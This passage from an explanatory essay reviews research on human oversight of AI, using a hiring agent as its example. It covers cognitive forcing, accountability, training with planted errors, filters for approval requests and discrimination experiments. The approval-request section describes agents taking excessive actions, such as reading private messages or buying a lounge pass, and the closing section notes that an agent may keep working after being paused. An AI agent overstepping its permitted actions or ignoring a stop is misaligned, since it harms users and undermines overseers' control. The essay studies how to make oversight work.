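Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see the AI's assessment before or after giving their own judgement. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty.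 Some saw the AI's assessment of each defendant before judging, and others saw it afterwards. The AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia use to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Officials see its rating first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Asking officials for their own rating first would take little extra work, since they have to consider the case anyway.

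Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from forcing on average, so an employer can't assume that a method that works on keen volunteers will work on all staff.

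The closest test on agents concerns the plans that many of them write before starting work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants received plans and drafts that an AI had written for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

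People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from people who got no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, identifying assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their results are too inconsistent to support this. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

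It is also strange to ask someone who has delegated a task to decide first. This takes a minute for an official who rates one inmate at a time, but someone overseeing an agent that has written a program could have to write the program themselves. The hiring manager could read a random 20 of the 400 applications before seeing what the agent did with them. That would take about an hour and might reveal patterns in the agent's decisions, but it would leave the other 380 decisions unchecked.

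### Making overseers answer for their decisions

Supporters of keeping a responsible human in charge expect accountability to make people careful. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites supporting evidence from a flight simulator study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

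Telling people that they are responsible may achieve much less. Kupfer and colleagues tested this in an experiment very like the hiring case, in which participants used a dashboard with AI recommendations to choose job applicants. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest got only general information. Participants who read about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility didn't, although the researchers had expected them to.

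One likely reason is that the flight-simulator participants expected to justify their performance to somebody, whereas a sentence on a screen has no consequences. If so, putting "the hiring manager is responsible for all decisions" in a company policy will do little to improve oversight unless somebody later asks the manager about particular hiring decisions.

The effectiveness of oversight also depends on what overseers have to answer for. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they expect to answer for how they decide, rather than for how the decision turns out. Judging managers on outcomes would be especially misleading in hiring. If a manager overrules an AI agent's rejection and hires somebody unsuitable, the employer sees the mistake, but the employer never finds out how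 well a rejected applicant would have done. A manager judged on outcomes is therefore safer accepting the agent's rejections.

Requiring people to answer for how they make decisions can also discourage corrections if the employer designs the requirement badly. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let some errors through because they can't think of a good enough explanation. An employer could avoid this by asking managers to explain a random sample of their decisions, including approvals, so that agreeing with the agent takes as much justification as overruling it.

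Adding a second overseer doesn't necessarily help. Kupfer and colleagues describe another flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. This suggests that the EU's rule that two people must confirm a remote identification may not reduce the bias, at least if they work together and see the same output. None of these experiments involved an AI agent.

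### Training with planted errors

Warnings seem to work better than reminders of responsibility, and experiencing the system's errors may work better still. In several studies of industrial process control that Kupfer and colleagues cite, the automated system gave participants wrong information during training. They relied on it less and checked it more in later tests.

People who rely less on a system after training don't necessarily oversee it better. The training could teach them to recognize the system's mistakes, or it could just make them suspicious of everything. In the second case, they would catch more errors but also raise many more false alarms. To tell the two apart, the employer has to include correct work in the test after training and count how much of it people reject.

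The best evidence on agents comes from a study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues. After getting feedback on their earlier programs, the programmers fixed more silent defects. Their checks also became more relevant, so they hadn't merely become more suspicious. But everyone got the feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice.

People who see bad recommendations don't always learn to reject them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked. A manager who approves a screening agent's bad rejection gets no sign that anything went wrong, so years of experience with the agent may teach the manager very little about its mistakes.

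Planting errors during normal work could provide that feedback and would also make errors less rare. If an agent misjudges four applicants in 400, the manager encounters an error about once in every 100 files, and adding 16 planted errors would raise that to about once in 20. The employer would need to use invented applicants, so that no real person loses an interview because of the exercise, and to tell managers promptly what they had missed. Managers would also learn to find the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, which may not be the kinds the agent makes.

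### Asking for approval less often

If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, an agent could ask only about actions that are risky or hard to undo. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three ways of deciding when to ask. None of the participants had a professional background in software. Of the 18 actions they supervised, 11 were necessary for the user's request, including booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went too far, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

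One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model had checked each action beforehand. It let eight through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules, telling the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

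| When the assistant asked | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| When an AI model referred the action | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| When the participant's own rules required it | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The AI filter removed nearly half of the approval requests. Participants who used it blocked about as many excessive actions as those who reviewed every request, since the difference between 60% and 54% could easily be due to chance. Both groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions (94% when reviewing every request and 97% with the filter). On this evidence, filtering saves people some effort but doesn't make them better at judging the remaining requests.

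People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among participants who had to review every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected, but the experiment can't show this, and some participants weren't randomly assigned to the rule-writing group. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport about the flight, for example, although nobody had asked it to.

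The filter in this experiment never let an excessive action through, but real filters will. Yan also built a working classifier for such rules and simulated a ban on each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the bans should have covered. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but led to more unnecessary requests.

How good a filter must be depends on how people use the time it saves. Suppose the hiring manager has four hours, and the agent has misjudged 40 of 400 applicants. Skimming every file for 36 seconds catches 10% of the errors, while reading carefully for four minutes per file catches 60% of the errors in the files read.

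| How the manager spends four hours | Files read | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims everything | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Reads a random selection carefully | 60 | 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Reads a selection from a good filter carefully | 60 | 24 | 14 |

Reading fewer files more carefully helps only if a person or program can tell in advance which files are likely to contain errors. For actions such as deleting a database, the type of action is a decent guide to how much harm an error would do. It doesn't help reviewers find applicants who were wrongly rejected, because those rejections look the same as the deserved ones.

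The timing of confirmation requests might also matter. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred an agent that asked for confirmation at points during a task to one that asked only at the end. This preference doesn't show that people find more errors when asked during the task, though it makes sense to catch errors early.

### Can overseers stop an AI from discriminating?

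The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run one of the largest experiments on human oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's recommendations in 55% of cases and were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one. They overruled nearly half of the recommendations, so they weren't approving everything automatically, but they didn't overrule the AI because of the discrimination. An employer who looked only at how often these overseers disagreed with the system would have thought they were doing their job well.

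Participants' own preconceptions affected which recommendations they accepted. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is the conflict of duties that Sterz and colleagues describe. To resolve that conflict, the employer would have to tell overseers when fairness justifies overruling the AI, and accept the results. Better explanations or more time wouldn't resolve it.

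Even a manager who cared only about fairness might not have noticed the bias. Suppose a screening agent takes a few points off every woman's score. Whenever it ranks a man above a woman, the files will usually contain something to justify the choice. The pattern becomes obvious only when somebody compares the rejection rates of men and women with similar qualifications across hundreds of applications. A data analyst could do that in an afternoon without reading any CVs. The participants in the experiment received advice, but an agent that sends rejections itself would be no easier to check one file at a time.

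### What organisations can do

Some researchers want organisations to test human oversight before relying on it, because remedies that look promising often fail. Green proposes this for governments, and Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human overseers only where they have proved effective in that specific case. None of the remedies has a strong enough record for an employer to skip testing.

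An employer would need to count the planted errors that managers catch, the good decisions they overturn and the hours they spend, all at the pace and with the interruptions of a normal day. It would also need to compare these results with those of the managers and the agent working separately.

Tests with planted errors need many of them to measure small improvements. If managers catch 16 of 40 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. Forty errors are therefore enough to distinguish a worthless check from a decent one, but to detect reliably that a new interface has raised the rate from 40% to 50%, the employer would need nearly 400 planted errors with each version. The study of the new Magentic-UI interface had 24. A vendor with many customers can run tests of this size more easily than any one customer can, although each customer would still have to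 check that its own managers perform similarly.

A manager who passes a test on a quiet morning may still miss errors in a week with two thousand applications. The employer could therefore limit how many files a manager reviews in a day, based on the pace at which managers caught enough errors in the test. If applications exceed the limit, the employer has to hire more reviewers, delay some decisions or acknowledge that some are made without human review. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should train overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, though the programmers' misplaced confidence suggests that people won't always notice when their own checking has become superficial.

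The overseer's job also has to be tolerable. Sterz and colleagues point out that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to stay informed, or even overrule the system to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers would be more likely to want to do the job well if the work were satisfying. Letting managers handle some applications from start to finish might make the work more satisfying, and would also maintain the skills they need to check the rest.

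Finally, overseers need the authority to stop the system. The hiring manager should be able to pause the agent without asking permission, and shouldn't be penalised if the pause proves unnecessary. Somebody should test the stop button from time to time, because the agent may keep working on tasks it has already started. The company could also hold every rejection email for a day, so that a manager who realises the agent has misread a file can still invite the applicant to an interview, though the delay itself doesn't catch errors.
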